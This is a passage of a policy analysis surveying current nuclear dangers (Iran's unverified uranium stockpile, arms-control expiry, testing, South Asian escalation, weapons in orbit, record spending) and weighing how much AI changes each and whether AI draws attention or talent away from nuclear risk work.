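Iran had about 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60% when Israel began bombing its nuclear sites on 13 June 2025. EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026) reports that the International Atomic Energy Agency can no longer establish how much there is or where it is. Weapons usually use uranium enriched to about 90%, but most of the work is already done at 60%. The agency treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235, the part that matters for a bomb, as enough for one weapon:

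440.9 × 0.60 / 25 ≈ 10.6

After further enrichment, the stockpile could therefore supply about ten bombs. Weiss (2026) adds in *IAEA unable to verify Iran’s uranium stockpile* that inspectors have never seen an enrichment plant that Iran declared the day before the bombing started, and do not know exactly where it is.

Inspectors normally track uranium with seals, cameras and repeated measurements. If this monitoring is interrupted, they have to measure everything again and reconstruct what happened from records, which gets harder with time. By November 2026 the interruption in Iran had lasted about 17 months. According to Asharq Al-Awsat's Arabic report *غروسي: لا نعرف أين مواد إيران النووية* (2026), Iran now refuses to readmit inspectors to the bombed sites without a wider political agreement. Some Iranians want their country to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

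American allies could also decide to build nuclear weapons if they stop trusting the United States to protect them. WiredGov's *New START Expiry* (2026) argues that the end of New START could further weaken that trust in Europe, and South Korean politicians have openly discussed building their own bomb. According to NTI's report on 2025, NTI and two other research groups set up a task force of former senior officials, which spent nearly a year on a strategy for preventing proliferation among both allies and adversaries.

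### Testing, South Asia and orbit

North Korea is the only country known to have tested a nuclear explosive this century. In October 2025 Trump ordered American testing to begin "immediately", but the United States had not set off a nuclear explosion by July 2026, when NTI published its report. Africanews' *US, Russia Seek New Arms Talks as Last Nuclear Pact Expires* (2026) reports that American officials have accused China of testing in secret, which China denies. The United States has carried out more than 1,000 tests and China about 45, so China would probably learn more from a general return to testing. NTI helped organize a campaign in Nevada, home of the American test site, where the legislature unanimously opposed new explosions.

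India and Pakistan attacked each other with missiles and drones for four days in May 2025, after gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-controlled Kashmir. Accidents are a danger too. In 2022 India mistakenly fired an unarmed cruise missile into Pakistan, which did not retaliate. In early 2025 the Nuclear Threat Initiative held separate workshops with Indian and Pakistani experts on fail-safe reviews, which are meant to prevent such mistakes.

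American officials have said since 2024 that Russia is developing a nuclear weapon to destroy satellites. A 1967 treaty bans nuclear weapons in orbit, but it has no inspectors to check what a satellite carries. A nuclear explosion in orbit could disable satellites belonging to every country, including Russia's own and those that warn of missile attacks.

### Record spending

The nuclear-armed states spent nearly $119 billion on their arsenals in 2025, according to International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons figures in *Global nuclear weapons spending hit record high in 2025* (2026). That was 17% to 20% more than in 2024, depending on which of the article's figures one uses. The United States spent $69.2 billion, more than the other eight combined, and accounted for almost three quarters of the increase. The figures for secretive states such as China are estimates, and the campaign wants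 to abolish the weapons, but spending clearly rose. Private funders spend perhaps $30 million a year on reducing nuclear dangers, about one dollar for every 4,000 that governments spend on the arsenals.

### How much AI changes each danger

| Danger | Effect of AI | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| No US-Russian limits | A little | AI can search satellite images for launchers but cannot count hidden warheads; the main obstacles are political |
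| China's buildup | A little now, possibly much later | China was expanding anyway, but better ways of finding its mobile missiles would give it another reason to build |
| Iran's uranium | Hardly at all | Inspectors need permission to enter and measure |
| New nuclear states | A little | AI may help with technical problems, but a bomb still needs scarce material and a political decision |
| Nuclear testing | Hardly at all | Better simulations slightly weaken the technical case for tests, but leaders may test to send a signal |
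| India and Pakistan | Possibly much | Flight times are short, so AI in warning systems could prevent a mistake or cause one |
| Nuclear weapons in orbit | Hardly at all | AI can help track satellites but does not change what an explosion would do |
| Larger arsenals and budgets | A little | AI adds some costs, but most of the money goes to warheads, missiles, submarines and bombers |

The two largest possible effects depend on technology that states may never deploy or that may not work as hoped, while the missing uranium and the missing treaty are already problems. An AI specialist could help with image analysis on either problem, but someone else would have to negotiate access and judge what inspectors found.

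### Whether AI has taken the attention

In the ChinaTalk interview, Vaddi remembers nuclear colleagues asking why they needed to discuss AI when "we have a lot of other problems". One of those problems was how many more weapons the United States needed. In June 2024, while still in the White House, Vaddi had said publicly that the country might have to deploy more.

Private funders have not forced those colleagues to switch topics. Open Nuclear Network's *Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Invites Applications to Address Today’s Nuclear Risks* offers $50,000 to $1 million for any credible project on reducing nuclear risks, and Longview Philanthropy also asks for research on arms control after New START. The government cuts that the Federation of American Scientists describes threaten treaty expertise more directly than AI does.

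Governments may be willing to discuss AI at the highest level even when they won't discuss arms control. The United States and China announced an AI dialogue in September 2026 while China was still refusing to negotiate over its arsenal. But China had refused for years before AI became urgent, so the AI dialogue did not replace nuclear talks that would have happened without it. It might even help, because officials who meet about AI can also discuss warning systems and accidents. NTI plans a dialogue with a Shanghai institute on nuclear risks, partly in connection with AI.

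Topics other than AI can also start such a conversation. Chinese experts attended NTI's second workshop on fail-safe reviews in Beijing in October 2025, and a Chinese government paper published the next month mentioned preventing accidental or unauthorized launches. NTI presents that mention as a result of its work, which is plausible but hard to prove.

### Whether AI brings in new people

Vaddi calls nuclear policy "a more stagnant field" than technology, but ChinaTalk's host replies that it is "boom time". There seems to be no count of nuclear specialists or their ages that could settle who is right. The evidence for decline comes mainly from former inspectors and MacArthur's grantees.

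The evidence that AI has brought young people into nuclear work is weaker. The Institute for Security and Technology's AI program mainly taught people who already worked on nuclear matters. A better example is Matthew Gentzel, who worked at OpenAI and for the national commission on AI and now helps run Longview's nuclear fund. His career shows that people can move from AI to nuclear work, but one case is little evidence of how many do.

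Public interest in nuclear war doesn't depend on AI either. More than 70 million people have watched *A House of Dynamite*, a film NTI advised on about a single missile flying toward the United States. The consortium also had far more promising proposals than it could fund, so the field seems to be shorter of money and secure jobs than of people who want to work on nuclear dangers.

New recruits could still be very useful. Someone who enters the field because of AI may later learn about missile defense or treaty law, provided an employer pays for the training and offers a job afterwards. Such training is unlikely to produce many treaty inspectors while no inspections are taking place. The government could preserve some inspection skills by having retired inspectors train younger officers at American bases, using real missiles and teams that try to deceive the officers. Even a few dozen people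 doing this full time would cost a tiny fraction of the $69.2 billion the United States spent on nuclear weapons in 2025.
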